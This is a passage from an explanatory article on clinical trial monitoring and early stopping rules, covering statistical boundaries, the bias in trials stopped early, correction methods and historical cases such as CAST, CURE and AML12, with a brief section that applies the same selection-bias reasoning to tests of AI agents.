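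*E-values for Adaptive Clinical Trials* (2026) applies a newer approach, anytime-valid monitoring, which lets researchers check the data as often as they like. An e-value is like the winnings of a gambler who bets against the claim that the treatment does nothing. If the claim is true, a gambler who starts with $1 has at most a one in 20 chance of ever reaching $20, so researchers can stop when the e-value reaches 20 and keep the false-positive rate at or below 5%. The disadvantage is that the boundary must be strict enough to allow for checks they may never make. *On Bayesian Sequential Clinical Trial Designs* (2021) similarly points out that researchers can use a less strict boundary than a related anytime-valid rule requires if they fix the times of their checks in advance.

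### Benefit, harm and futility

All of this concerns the risk of claiming a benefit that isn't real, but boards usually need less evidence to stop for harm. Suppose the board of the 1,000-patient trial stopped for harm whenever the z-score reached 1.96 in the wrong direction. At the first look, 44 deaths against 30 would be enough. Over five looks, the board would wrongly stop a treatment with no effect about 7% of the time.

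A board can tolerate that false-stop rate because a false finding of harm mostly leaves patients on the usual treatment, although they may lose a good new one, whereas a false finding of benefit may lead doctors to give patients a useless treatment for years. Doctors also need to know that a new treatment is better than the old one before they recommend it, but they can reject it without knowing that it is worse. DeMets and Lan cite a 1967 report in which a committee that became influential in trial monitoring said that researchers shouldn't continue a trial merely to establish harm.

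This can stop a trial very early. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats, and it ended because of unexpected harm when fewer than 10% of the expected events had occurred.

There are exceptions. The FDA suggests that if a treatment seems to improve the main outcome, a board may need a more precise estimate of a possible side effect before deciding whether the benefit is worth the risk. Checking the data repeatedly can also produce false alarms about harm. The board has milder options too, such as lowering the dose, excluding patients who seem at particular risk, or telling participants about the new danger.

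The remaining reason to stop is futility. A common measure is conditional power, the probability of a significant final result given the data so far and an assumption about the patients still to come. If t is the fraction of information collected and Z is the current z-score, then

conditional power = Φ( [Z√t + θ(1 − t) − 1.96] / √(1 − t) ),

where θ is the average final z-score if the assumption is right. (This version leaves out any adjustment for interim looks.) Ciolino and colleagues say that trials typically count as futile when the figure is below 10–20%.

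Conditional power depends heavily on the effect assumed for the remaining patients. Suppose a trial was designed to have a 90% chance of detecting the effect its planners hoped for, and its z-score is 0.5 at the halfway point. If the remaining patients show that effect, θ is 3.24 and conditional power is 51%. If they continue the current trend, it is 4%, and if the treatment does nothing, it is 1%, so the trial is futile under either of those assumptions.

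Planners can be very optimistic. In eight of the trials Pocock surveyed, they based their calculations on a doubling of median survival or of the median time without disease. A board that accepted such assumptions could keep a hopeless trial going for a long time. But the trend halfway through a trial may be little more than noise, so it makes sense for a board to consider several assumptions.

The SHINE trial of blood sugar control set its futility boundary as a series of P values. Stopping at the first look required a P value of at least 0.949, so the groups had to be almost identical. The threshold fell to 0.896, 0.652 and then 0.293 at the fourth look, when the trial stopped. As with O'Brien-Fleming, stopping was hard early on and became easier as the data accumulated.

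### Rules that boards may override

SHINE's futility boundary was non-binding, so the board could recommend continuing after the results crossed it. With a binding boundary, the trial has to stop. Whether a boundary is binding also affects the trial's statistical calculations.

Some trials of useless treatments look bad halfway through and then produce a false positive by chance. A binding futility rule would stop those trials early, so a statistician can make the benefit boundary slightly easier to cross and still keep the false-positive rate at 5%. But if the board overrides the futility rule, those trials continue and the rate exceeds 5%. With a non-binding rule, the statistician calculates the benefit boundary as if the futility rule didn't exist, so the board can override the futility rule without pushing the rate above 5%. *An introduction to group sequential methods* (2023) describes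 non-binding rules as the more usual choice.

ICH's *E20 Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials* (2025), draft guidance from an international body of drug regulators and companies, also recommends it. A decision about futility may depend on safety or other outcomes, and ICH doesn't think a formula can usually settle it. A board has less freedom to stop before the results reach a benefit boundary, because if the researchers then claim success, the calculated false-positive rate no longer applies.

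ICH wants sponsors to specify the timing of interim analyses and the stopping rules before the trial begins, and to justify them. It also warns against looking for benefit too early. A boundary can control false positives even with very few patients, but data from so few patients may show little about side effects, especially if the treatment is meant for long-term use. Trials usually need a minimum number of patients or length of follow-up before the first analysis for benefit.

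Results also keep arriving after a decision to stop. In the Brazilian stroke trial, the interim analysis covered 174 patients, but 221 had joined by the time enrollment ended. ICH asks sponsors to report both the interim analysis and the analysis of all patients. The two results were nearly the same in that trial, though estimates from trials that stop early for benefit tend to be too high.

The FDA's draft guidance deals more with the people who apply the rule. It recommends that the board and the trial's leaders agree on a written monitoring plan, and that the board's charter be in place before any interim analysis. It strongly recommends a board for trials in which patients risk death or serious illness, but FDA regulations require one only for certain emergency research without consent. *SPIRIT 2025*, the guideline for trial protocols by Hróbjartsson and colleagues, recommends that researchers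 who don't plan a board explain why.

Neither regulatory document was final at last report. Advarra's *The Data Monitoring Committee Charter Is Now a Strategic Governance Document* describes the FDA's guidance as a draft that isn't in effect. Eglovitch (2026) reports in *ICH adopts GCP Annex 2, announces progress on other guidelines* that ICH's June 2026 meeting led to the adoption of an annex on good clinical practice, but E20 was not among the guidelines adopted.

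Drug companies have generally praised E20 but object to having to justify adaptive designs, which include trials with planned early stopping. Eglovitch (2026) reports in *EU pharmaceutical groups suggest fixes to ICH E20 guideline* that they argue this takes more effort than justifying an ordinary trial. The complaint seems strongest for simple stopping rules, because ICH accepts that a carefully planned interim analysis may add very little uncertainty, whereas a trial that changes several features at once may add a lot.

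### A rule for the first ten participants

Small early trials often use simpler rules. Consider "pause if two or more of the first ten participants have a serious event". If each participant independently has a probability p of a serious event, the chance of a pause is

1 − (1 − p)¹⁰ − 10p(1 − p)⁹.

With a true rate of 5%, this is about 9%. With a true rate of 30%, it is about 85%. If 5% is acceptable and 30% is not, then the rule wrongly pauses 9% of acceptable trials and misses 15% of unacceptable ones. Requiring more or fewer events would change both figures:

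| Events needed for a pause | Chance of a pause at a 5% rate | Chance of a pause at a 30% rate |
|---|---|---|
| One | 40% | 97% |
| Two | 9% | 85% |
| Three | 1% | 62% |

Anyone can fill in this table without knowing which treatment the trial will test, so people can judge the rule separately from the treatment. Waiting for three events would be a poor rule for a trial where a 30% rate is a real possibility, even if the treatment later turned out to be harmless. It would also be a mistake to pause after one event if the patients are so ill that some serious events are bound to happen.

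Suppose the researchers plan to treat 100 people one at a time, and that a pause ends the trial for good. Without a rule, a treatment with a 30% rate would cause about 30 serious events. With the two-event rule, the trial would treat about 20 people on average and cause about six events. About 70% of those events would come from the 15% of trials that passed the first ten participants without a pause, because this rule offers no protection after that.

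The calculation also assumes that each event is noticed before the next person starts treatment. Pocock pointed out that a tumor's response can take weeks to appear, and suggested waiting three months before counting it. Patients keep joining during such a delay. If serious events were equally slow to appear, all ten participants might have had the treatment before anyone noticed the second event.

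With a one-event rule and no delay, the average number of serious events would fall from about six to fewer than two, but the treatment would be no safer. Each person who received it would still have a 30% chance of a serious event, as would a patient who later received it from a doctor with no stopping rule.

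## What early stopping does to the evidence about a treatment

A trial that stops early because a treatment is doing well usually makes the treatment look better than it is. Early results swing widely by chance, and a monitoring board is most likely to stop the trial during an upswing. After that, there are no results from later patients to correct the estimate.

Medical Xpress (2015) describes a leukemia trial in which patients given an extra course of treatment seemed, early on, much less likely to die. The monitoring committee had no stopping rule and thought such a large effect was clinically implausible, so the trial continued. By the end, 157 patients had died in the group with the extra course and 140 in the other group. If the committee had stopped the trial when the benefit looked largest, doctors might have given the extra course for years.

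### A trial in two halves

Suppose a treatment helps 10 more patients in every 100 recover. A trial tests it in two equal halves, and luck makes the benefit in each half look like 0, 10 or 20 points, with equal probability. The board stops the trial if the first half shows 20. There are nine equally likely trials:

| First half | Board's decision | Reported benefit in the three trials | Benefit if all three finished |
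|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Continue | 0, 5, 10 | 0, 5, 10 |
| 10 | Continue | 5, 10, 15 | 5, 10, 15 |
| 20 | Stop | 20, 20, 20 | 10, 15, 20 |

The three trials that stop all report twice the true benefit. The six that continue report 7.5 on average, which is too low because this group excludes the trials with the luckiest starts. The average over all nine is 11.7. So the estimates are too high by an average of 1.7 points across all the trials (the unconditional bias) and by 10 points among those that stop (a conditional bias).

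Stopping causes only half of that 10-point exaggeration. If the three lucky trials had finished, they would still have reported 15 on average, because their final results would have included their lucky first halves.

The same pattern appears in more realistic calculations. Robertson, Choodari-Oskooei and colleagues (2022), in *Point estimation for adaptive trial designs II*, simulated a trial called MUSEC, which tested a cannabis extract for muscle stiffness in people with multiple sclerosis. Their version had one interim analysis and an O'Brien-Fleming boundary. They ran 100,000 simulated trials for each of three true benefits, measured as the extra percentage of patients who got relief:

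| True benefit | Chance of stopping early | Average result if stopped | Average result if continued | Average over all trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 15% | 18.8 | 8.7 | 10.3 |
| 14 | 37% | 19.7 | 11.3 | 14.4 |
| 18 | 65% | 21.2 | 13.2 | 18.4 |

Averaged over all trials, the bias is less than half a point. Among the trials that stopped early, the weakest treatment looked nearly as good as the strongest, because no trial could stop with a measured benefit below about 15.8 points. The measured benefit in a stopped trial is therefore little help in judging whether the true benefit is 10 or 18 points. The stop itself is more informative, because trials of the stronger treatment are over four times as likely to stop early.

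### Truncated trials in the medical literature

*Randomized Trials Stopped Early for Benefit* (Montori, Devereaux and colleagues, 2005) reviewed 143 trials that stopped early because their interim results favored the treatment. The median trial had counted only 66 events when it stopped. The median risk ratio was 0.53, so the treatment typically seemed to cut the risk almost in half. Montori and colleagues considered effects this large implausible and advised doctors to be skeptical of them.

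A small trial can hardly stop early unless its observed effect is about that large, though. Halfway through a trial with one interim analysis, the O'Brien-Fleming boundary requires a z-score of about 2.8. With 66 events, that corresponds to a relative risk of roughly 0.5. With 500 events, a relative risk of about 0.78 would be enough. Small trials that stopped at such a boundary would report relative risks close to the median of 0.53 whether the treatments were excellent or merely good, so the median alone can't show how much the trials exaggerated the effects.

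*Stopping Randomized Trials Early for Benefit and Estimation of Treatment Effects* (Bassler, Briel and colleagues, 2010) compared 91 trials that stopped early with 424 that asked the same 63 questions but did not stop early. Reviewers who couldn't see the results judged whether the trials were similar enough to compare. For each question, the researchers divided the relative risk in the trials that stopped early by the pooled relative risk in the others.

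The average ratio was 0.71, with a confidence interval from 0.65 to 0.77. If a treatment cut the risk by 20% in the other trials, it would typically show a cut of about 43% in the truncated trials. For 39 of the 63 questions, the other trials together showed no statistically significant benefit.

The large gaps, with ratios below 0.75, came from truncated trials with fewer than 500 events. In trials with more events, the ratio was 0.88. A formal stopping rule made no significant difference after adjustment for the number of events. This makes sense because a stopping boundary limits how often a useless treatment is declared effective. It can do that well even if the trials stopped early exaggerate the benefits of useful treatments.

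Some of the gap may have little to do with early stopping. Small trials tend to give more favorable results anyway, partly because journals are more likely to publish the favorable ones. *The Impact of Study Size on COVID‐19 Treatment Outcomes* (2026) compared small and large trials without regard to early stopping and found a ratio of odds ratios, a related measure, of 0.85. But Bassler and colleagues point out that publication bias would also have made the trials they used for comparison look more favorable, so the true gap would be larger than the ratio of 0.71 suggests.

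### The argument over the comparison

The medical journal JAMA, which had published the review, printed four critical letters that July. Berry, Carlin and Connor (2010), in *Bias and Trials Stopped Early for Benefit*, said the review made a basic logical error by sorting trials into two groups by their results and then finding that the results differed. They compared this to running a trial, moving the patients who did well into the treatment group and those who did badly into the control group, and announcing that the treatment worked.

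The nine imaginary trials support this objection. If all nine had finished, the three with the best starts would have averaged 15 and the other six 7.5. The first average is twice the second, even though all nine trials tested the same treatment and none stopped early.

Goodman, Donald Berry and Wittes added that bias is a property of a procedure, so it makes no sense to apply the word to a subset of the results. (Scott Berry wrote the first letter.) They also warned against leaving trials that stopped early out of a meta-analysis, which pools several trials into one estimate. In the example, each stopped trial has half as many patients as a finished one. If every patient counts equally, the nine trials together give the correct benefit of exactly 10 points. Leaving out the three stopped trials lowers the estimate to 7.5.

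This works for any rule that depends only on the results so far. Such a rule affects how many patients contribute to the total, but it doesn't change the next patient's chance of a good outcome. The method does require someone to run and publish the other trials, which is one of the points Bassler's group addressed in its reply.

Guyatt, Bassler and Montori, who wrote the reply, accepted that their comparison wasn't perfect, because the ideal comparison trials, those with no provision for early stopping, are rare and hard to identify. They agreed that trials which could have stopped early but didn't would slightly underestimate the benefit. But when they compared the truncated trials with all the trials, including the truncated ones, the ratio was still 0.85. They also suggested that an apparent success may have a "freezing effect" on later research, so the trials that would correct the average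 never take place.

The 0.85 is fairer than the 0.71, but it doesn't fully answer the objection about sorting. Pooling all nine trials in the example gives the right answer, and the three that stopped still report twice as much. Any group of trials selected for good results will show such a gap.

The freezing effect is easier to check. *Randomized trials addressing a similar question are commonly published after a trial* (Murad, Guyatt and colleagues, 2017) found at least one later trial on a similar question for 102 of 207 truncated trials, so a truncated trial often doesn't end research on its question. Nobody knows how many of the other 105 would have been followed by another trial if they had run to completion.

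Trials run after one that stopped early can matter a great deal. Murad and colleagues describe a trial of bisoprolol, a beta-blocker, in high-risk patients having surgery on their blood vessels. The trial stopped early because the drug seemed to prevent many heart attacks and cardiac deaths, and American and European guidelines then recommended it. Later trials found a smaller reduction in heart attacks, along with more strokes and possibly more deaths.

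In their letter, Ellenberg, DeMets and Fleming agreed that truncated trials tend to overestimate benefits, but they described the bias as modest and said existing statistical methods could correct it. They argued that if a treatment clearly saves lives, it would be ethically troubling to keep assigning patients to the alternative just to get a more precise estimate. They would not have objected to a paper that only asked for adjusted estimates.

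That seems right about the estimate of benefit, but an adjustment can't recover information about side effects that the trial stopped too soon to collect. Robertson and colleagues describe a trial of vitamin E in premature babies that stopped at about half its planned size because the vitamin seemed to reduce bleeding inside the skull. A later review found that the vitamin also increased the risk of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, which the trial had not detected.

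Much of the disagreement is about which average matters. On the podcast *In the Interim*, Scott Berry, whose company designs trials, and Viele recall Berry's dispute with Guyatt over a medical device. Berry had calculated that early stopping would bias the estimated success rate by about one percentage point, averaged over all possible trials. Guyatt wanted to know the bias among the trials that stopped early. Berry replied that this wasn't bias, but by his account the device company had to give up early stopping.

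Viele, his co-host, has a little more sympathy for Guyatt's question. In Viele's example, a treatment has a true effect of 1, and a trial of 100 patients can stop after 50 or 75. The average estimate is 1.07 over all trials and 1.5 among those that stop after 50. A regulator choosing rules for hundreds of trials should care mostly about the average over all trials, 1.07. A doctor reading about a trial that stopped after 50 patients has more reason to worry about the 1.5, but how much more depends on how common highly effective treatments are.

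### Cancer trials and a simulation

In the remaining letter, Korn, Freidlin and Mooney of the US National Cancer Institute argued that cancer trials stopped early had given results accurate enough to improve treatment sooner. One trial had stopped randomizing patients after enrolling only 90 who could be evaluated. Five years later, 26% of those given radiotherapy as well as chemotherapy were alive, compared with none of those given chemotherapy alone. Bassler's group answered that the ratio for all the cancer and blood-disease trials in their review was 0.75, much the same as for the rest.

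A 2009 study by Korn, Freidlin and Mooney provided better evidence. It followed 18 of the institute's trials after they stopped early for positive results. *Equipoise lost in pancreatic cancer* (Vora and Bates, 2026) reports that the effect at the final analysis was comparable or only modestly smaller in 17 of them.

This is reassuring, but a new trial would be a stronger test, because the final analysis of a truncated trial still includes the patients whose good luck may have stopped it. When the three lucky trials in the example run to completion, their average falls from 20 to 15, which might well count as modestly smaller, but the true effect is 10. Bassler and colleagues also objected that the cancer researchers' work didn't cover treatments with little or no true effect.

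In a recent trial of daraxonrasib for pancreatic cancer, patients on the drug survived for a median of 13.2 months, compared with 6.7 months on chemotherapy. These figures come from an interim analysis with a median follow-up of only 8.5 months. Vora and Bates have no doubt that the drug works, and think the trial might have looked for benefit sooner, but they expect the 13.2 months to change as follow-up continues.

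Researchers rarely know a treatment's true effect, so Liu and Garrison (2022), in *Overestimation of benefit when clinical trials stop early*, simulated a million trials in which the effect was known. They modeled these on a typical trial stopped early, with about 500 patients and one interim analysis. Eight physicians and pharmacists agreed on a plausible mix of drugs. Half would do nothing, 5% would be harmful, and the rest would reduce the risk of an event by about 15% (39% of drugs), about 35% (5%) or about 60% (1%).

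About 4.7% of the trials stopped early. In those trials, the median observed risk reduction was 55%, while the median true reduction was 39%. Nearly nine in ten overestimated the benefit. The stopping rule was still good at picking out effective drugs, since fewer than 1% of the stopped trials involved a harmful drug and a true reduction of 39% is far better than most drugs in the mix could offer.

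When Liu and Garrison assumed that fewer drugs worked, the median overestimate rose from 15 percentage points to 24. Making the boundary stricter, by raising the required z-score from 2 to 3, reduced the overestimate by only about one point. The number of events mattered much more, and about 250 were enough to keep the overestimate below five points.

Liu and Garrison also report an overestimate of only 5 points if such trials run to completion. Stopping early doesn't necessarily account for the other 10 points, because the two estimates come from different groups of trials. The 5-point figure comes from all the completed trials that reached statistical significance, about 243,000, whereas only about 47,000 had crossed the interim boundary. The larger group includes many trials that never had a lucky start.

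### Correcting the estimate

One common correction, which John Whitehead proposed, estimates how much the stopping rule inflates results on average and subtracts that amount. The difficulty is that the inflation depends on the true effect, which nobody knows. For a trial with one interim analysis, it is

bias(θ) = (I₂ − I₁) / (I₂√I₁) × φ(e − θ√I₁).

Here θ is the true effect and e is the interim boundary. I₁ and I₂ are the statistical information at the interim and final analyses, and φ is the height of the standard normal curve.

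Robertson and colleagues apply this to the real MUSEC data. At the end of the trial, 42 of 143 patients on the cannabis extract had relief from stiffness, compared with 21 of 134 on the placebo, a difference of 13.70 percentage points. The boundary was 2.797, and I₁ and I₂ were about 313 and 394. The calculation then goes like this:

1. Suppose the true benefit is the observed 13.70 points. The formula gives an average inflation of 0.43 points.
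2. Subtract that from the observed result, which leaves 13.27.
3. If the true benefit is 13.27, the inflation is slightly smaller, 0.42 points. Subtracting this from 13.70 gives 13.28.
4. Repeat until the answer stops changing. It settles at 13.28.

The correction is small because it allows for the average bias across all trials. But MUSEC didn't stop at its interim analysis, and trials that continue tend to underestimate the benefit. Correcting for that conditional bias raises the estimate instead, to 17.2 or 19.1 points depending on the method. Robertson and colleagues slightly prefer conditional corrections but note that statisticians disagree. Researchers should therefore choose a method before they see the data, so that they can't pick the answer they like best.

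When a trial stops at the interim analysis, the first kind of correction, as Robertson and colleagues apply it, leaves the result unchanged, even though these results are the most exaggerated. A conditional correction would reduce them, but it is very unstable. In the simulated MUSEC trials, it would reduce a reported benefit of 18.8 points to about 10 and one of 21.2 points to about 18, so a 2.4-point difference between reported results would become a difference of about 8 points.

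Goodman, Berry and Wittes preferred to shrink a surprising estimate toward what is plausible. Suppose a trial like MUSEC stops with an estimated benefit of 19.7 points and a standard error (the typical size of a chance deviation) of 5.7. Suppose too that similar treatments have had true benefits averaging 5 points, with a standard deviation of 7. The combined estimate is about 14 points when the more precise source gets more weight. A skeptic who expected an average benefit of zero, with a standard deviation of 5, would get about 9.

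Few researchers correct their results for early stopping. Only 14 of Montori's 143 trial reports gave adjusted results, and only five of those included an adjusted estimate of benefit. Robertson and colleagues cite a later review of 46 trials that stopped early, mostly for futility. Three of those trials disclosed a correction. The checklist in Hopewell, Chan and colleagues (2025), *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, calls for an explanation of why a trial stopped, but it has no separate item for a corrected estimate.

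### Whether the stopping rule should matter

The shrinkage calculation didn't use the stopping rule, but Whitehead's correction requires it. Statisticians have argued for decades about whether a stopping rule should affect what people conclude from the data.

Suppose researchers compare two treatments in pairs of patients. The new treatment does better in nine of twelve pairs, and its third loss comes in the last pair. If the researchers had planned to test exactly twelve pairs, the one-sided P value would be 0.073. If they had planned to continue until the third loss, it would be 0.033. The outcomes are the same in both cases, but only the second result is significant at the 5% level.

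The likelihood principle holds that the two results are equally good evidence. If the new treatment has a probability p of winning each pair, the probability of the data is proportional to p⁹(1 − p)³ under either plan. According to the principle, that expression contains everything the data can show about p. Under either plan, the decision to stop depended only on the results so far, so it adds no information about p beyond those results. In 1962 the statistician Allan Birnbaum derived the principle from two others that many of his colleagues accepted, though critics, including the philosopher Deborah Mayo, dispute his proof.

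Bayesian statisticians generally accept the principle. They start with a prior, which is a judgment of how likely each possible effect is, and update it as data arrive. The principle also fits a common intuition that a researcher's private intentions can't change how well a drug works.

Frequentist statisticians judge a method by how often it would mislead people over many uses, which depends on when those people would have stopped the trial. Their best example is the researcher who keeps testing until the result is significant. If the treatment is useless, a researcher who checks the results up to 1,000 times has a 53% chance of a false positive. Knowing that a trial worked this way should be of some use to a reader.

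Bayesians have a good reply to at least the most alarming version of this. If a treatment does nothing, the chance that the data will ever favor a specific rival hypothesis by 20 to 1 is at most one in 20, however often anyone looks. The same guarantee protects the e-value gambler. But it doesn't protect a Bayesian who starts out thinking that all effects, however large, are equally likely, and who would therefore take the 19.7 points at face value.

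Viele says that a Bayesian calculation corrects the exaggeration automatically, which is true if the prior matches the real mix of treatments. Liu and Garrison's experts could only guess at that mix, and a more pessimistic guess made the exaggeration much worse. Someone who doubts the prior has good reason to check how the method performs under the actual stopping rule, even if the likelihood principle is correct.

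The two sides disagree less about trials stopped early than this suggests, since neither has to accept the raw estimate. And under the likelihood principle, readers can ignore a stopping rule only if they have all the data the rule used. If a company runs five trials and publishes only the one that stopped early, a Bayesian needs to know about the other four.

### Results from AI tests

AI developers also decide when to end a test by looking at how it is going, and results selected this way need correcting before they count as evidence for a design. Suppose a company tries 100 AI agents on ten supervised tasks each and drops any agent that makes two or more serious mistakes. If every agent has a 30% chance of making a serious mistake on each task, about 15 will get through, as with the rule for the first ten participants in a drug trial. Those 15 will have made serious mistakes on about 8%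 of their tasks, although they are no better than the 85 the company dropped.

The error can also make a design look worse than it is. Bassler and colleagues point out that findings of harm are as vulnerable to this bias as findings of benefit. An agent with a true mistake rate of 5% has about a 9% chance of failing the same test, and if it fails, it will have made mistakes on at least two of the ten tasks, or 20%. The company may be right to drop it as a precaution, but it shouldn't quote that 20% as the agent's true mistake rate.

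The simplest remedy is to ignore the results that influenced the decision and collect new ones. In MUSEC, the patients who joined after the interim analysis give an estimate of 11.4 points. Its standard error is 11.1 points, because those patients supplied only about a fifth of the information. Robertson and colleagues advise against using such estimates in trials because they waste patients' data.

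AI developers often have more room to run extra tests. If the tasks run on a test system where mistakes do no damage, the company could give each of the 15 surviving agents another 200 tasks, and their true error rate of about 30% would soon be clear. The company would have to report those results whatever they were, because rerunning the test until an agent did well would bring back the same bias.

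## What monitoring boards have decided in practice

A stopping rule's error rates hold only if the board follows the rule, and boards often don't. Wittes (2022), in *Interim Boundaries or Guidelines*, lists trials that continued after the results had crossed a boundary, and others that stopped although no boundary applied. Wittes, a statistician who has sat on monitoring boards, calls them boundaries but uses them as guidelines. DeMets, Furberg and Friedman (2006), in *Data Monitoring in Clinical Trials*, collected 29 case studies, many by people who had taken part, and concluded that no rule or algorithm can replace a board's judgment. Some of the cases support that conclusion, though experienced board members could be expected to reach it.

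The people who receive a board's advice don't always take it. Kleist, writing in Applied Clinical Trials, describes ASCOT, a trial of blood pressure drugs. In October 2003 its board suggested ending the trial because more patients were dying on atenolol than on amlodipine. The investigators thought the gap might even out, so they continued. In December 2004 mortality was 24% higher with atenolol, and they stopped the trial at once.

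A trial can also stop after its board has voted to continue. *Data and Safety Monitoring Board and the Ratio Decidendi of the Trial* (Stanev, 2015) recounts a trial of estrogen in about 10,000 postmenopausal women, part of the Women's Health Initiative. The women on estrogen were having more strokes, with no sign of less heart disease, but the results hadn't crossed any boundary for harm. The board voted 5–4 to continue. Its members rated their conviction from 0 (definitely stop) to 100 (definitely continue), and the ratings ran from 45 to 55. The sponsor, a US government institute, convened a new panel, and the trial stopped.

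### What published reports show

Tharmanathan, Calvert and colleagues (2008) give the broadest count in *The use of interim data and Data Monitoring Committee recommendations*. They searched eight leading medical journals from 2000 to 2005 and found 586 randomized trials that reported a monitoring board or interim analyses. Of these, 444 (76%) continued as planned, and another 13 apparently ran longer. The other 129 stopped early: 53 for benefit, 22 for harm, 28 for futility and 26 for other reasons.

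The 76% includes trials whose boards had nothing to decide and trials whose boards overrode a boundary, so it isn't the share of trials that should have continued under the rule. Tharmanathan and colleagues also warn that many trials that stop early are never published in a journal, so the true share of early stops may be higher. *Towards high-quality and timely interim analyses in adaptive trials*, a 2026 review, found that the board decided whether to stop or continue in most of the studies that reported who made the decision. This suggests that sponsors usually accept the board's advice, but it doesn't show how good the advice was.

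Outsiders can rarely find out what monitoring boards have decided, because the boards meet in private and seldom publish their reasons. Confidentiality is useful during a trial, since investigators who knew the interim results might treat or recruit patients differently. Stanev argues that it shouldn't prevent boards from explaining their decisions after the trial.

Boards can also affect a trial's evidence without stopping the trial. In 28 of the 586 trials, interim results led to recommendations that could have biased the findings, mostly about the number of patients. One of these trials, CAPRICORN, tested carvedilol in heart attack patients, with death as the main outcome. The board noticed that fewer patients were dying than expected. The steering committee then added a second main outcome, death or admission to hospital for heart trouble, and assigned it 0.045 of the 0.05 significance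 level, leaving 0.005 for deaths alone. The P value was 0.30 for the new outcome and 0.03 for deaths, so the trial failed on both, although the result for deaths would have met the original threshold of 0.05.

### Two early benefits

The leukemia trial whose board distrusted a large early benefit was AML12, run by Britain's Medical Research Council. It compared five courses of chemotherapy with four. A hazard ratio is the death rate in one group divided by the death rate in the other, so a value below 1 favors the fifth course:

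| Analysis | Patients | Hazard ratio (95% confidence interval) | P value |
|---|---|---|---|
| First review in 1998 | 340 | 0.47 (0.29–0.77) | 0.003 |
| Second review in 1998 | 480 | 0.55 (0.38–0.80) | 0.002 |
| Report in 2003 | 1,078 | 1.09 (0.87–1.37) | 0.4 |

Wheatley and Clayton (2003), in *Be sceptical about unexpected large apparent treatment effects*, looked for a clinical reason why the benefit disappeared, such as a change in the type of patient, and found none. They put it down to chance. Burnett, Hills and colleagues, in *Attempts to optimize induction and consolidation treatment in acute myeloid leukemia*, later confirmed that the fifth course didn't improve survival and suspected that it harmed older patients.

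The case doesn't quite support Wheatley and Clayton's conclusion that trials shouldn't use fixed stopping rules based on a P value. The two P values correspond to z-scores of about 3.0 and 3.1, and the widths of the confidence intervals imply roughly 65 and 110 deaths, compared with 297 in the later analysis. Pocock's boundary of 2.41 would have stopped the trial at the first review. An O'Brien-Fleming boundary, with 297 deaths as the planned total, would have required z-scores of about 4.4 and then 3.4, so the trial would have continued. The board deserves credit for its decision to continue, but it could have reached the same decision without any medical knowledge by strictly applying the O'Brien-Fleming boundary.

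In Applied Clinical Trials, Kleist describes two similar cases in which the board continued the trial despite an early benefit. In a trial of tifacogin for severe sepsis, survival was 10 percentage points higher on the drug after 722 patients, but there was no benefit after 1,754. In the CHARM trials of candesartan for heart failure, the drug initially seemed to cut deaths by 24%, which met the criterion for stopping, but the final reduction was 9%. Kleist chose these examples to warn against stopping early, so they can't show how often an early benefit lasts.

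The CURE trial tested clopidogrel, an anti-clotting drug, in patients with unstable angina or a mild type of heart attack who were already taking aspirin. Wittes was on its monitoring board. The stopping boundary was a z-score of 4 in the first half of the trial and 3 in the second. The z-score was 2.4 at the first interim analysis. At the second, when about two-thirds of the expected events had occurred, it was 3.3, which was above the boundary.

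The board didn't stop the trial. Patients on clopidogrel were having more minor bleeding, and seven had bled into the brain compared with one on placebo. The trial had only about three months left, and the board wanted to know whether the bleeding might outweigh the benefit. It didn't tell the principal investigator that the results had crossed the boundary.

The CURE board was still within its stopping rule, although people often cite the trial as a case of a board overriding its rule. The rule required the results to cross the boundary at two consecutive analyses at least three months apart before the board would consider stopping, and they had crossed it only once.

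By the end the z-score was about 4, and clopidogrel had cut the risk of a heart attack, stroke or cardiovascular death by 20%. Seven patients on clopidogrel had bled inside the skull, against five on placebo, so the earlier 7–1 count was at least partly chance, much like the early benefit in AML12. Major bleeding overall was still more common on clopidogrel, at 3.7% against 2.7%. The final result is good evidence for the drug. It also supports the board's decision to continue, which produced a much better answer about bleeding, though a few patients on placebo probably had heart attacks in those last months that clopidogrel would have prevented.

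### Tamoxifen and the heart-rhythm drugs

The Breast Cancer Prevention Trial randomly assigned 13,388 women at increased risk of breast cancer to tamoxifen or a placebo, to test whether a drug already used to treat the disease could also prevent it. In the spring of 1998, the investigators followed their board's advice and announced the results about 14 months early. Their main report recorded invasive breast cancer in 89 women on tamoxifen and 175 on placebo, a reduction of 49%. Tamoxifen also had serious risks, with 36 cancers of the lining of the uterus against 15 on placebo, and 18 blood clots in the lungs against six.

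Critics in Europe, where similar trials were still running, thought the announcement premature. Smaller British and Italian trials reported no clear benefit that summer, but in 2002 a larger international trial, IBIS-I, found a 32% reduction in breast cancer. After seven years, the original trial still showed a 43% reduction, even though women in the placebo group could take tamoxifen once they knew the results. The early estimate held up fairly well, probably because it rested on 264 cancers, far more than in most trials stopped early.

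The later results support both tamoxifen for preventing breast cancer and the board's reading of the data. It is harder to say whether the board should have recommended stopping. Once women on placebo could switch, the trial had little chance of showing whether tamoxifen saved lives. Long follow-up of IBIS-I found fewer breast cancers but no reduction in deaths from the disease. The case for stopping is therefore stronger for someone who places great value on preventing cancer in itself than for someone who cares mainly about deaths.

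The harm in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) was much less ambiguous. In the 1980s doctors widely prescribed encainide and flecainide to people who had irregular heartbeats after a heart attack, because such heartbeats predict sudden death. The trial enrolled patients whose heartbeats had already improved on one of its drugs and randomly assigned them to a drug or a placebo. In April 1989, on the board's advice, the investigators stopped both drugs. Their first report counted 56 deaths among 730 patients on the drugs and 22 among 725 on placebo, over an average of ten months. The excess persisted in the final count, with 63 deaths among 755 patients on the drugs and 26 among 743 on placebo.

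This is strong evidence against the drugs, and the stopping rule plainly worked, but much of the credit belongs to the placebo group. Doctors had watched patients take these drugs for years without seeing the danger, because they naturally attributed sudden deaths in heart patients to the disease. A board with no comparison group would probably have missed it too. The rule helped because it was ready so early in the trial, a need that DeMets and colleagues emphasized in the subtitle of their chapter on CAST, "The Need To Be Prepared Early".

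The trial continued with a third drug, moricizine, because there weren't yet enough results to judge it. It also ended early, in 1991. During the first two weeks of treatment, 17 of 665 patients on moricizine died or had a cardiac arrest, compared with three of 660 who weren't taking it. Continuing with moricizine turned out badly, but it isn't clear that the decision was unreasonable in 1989.

### Aducanumab

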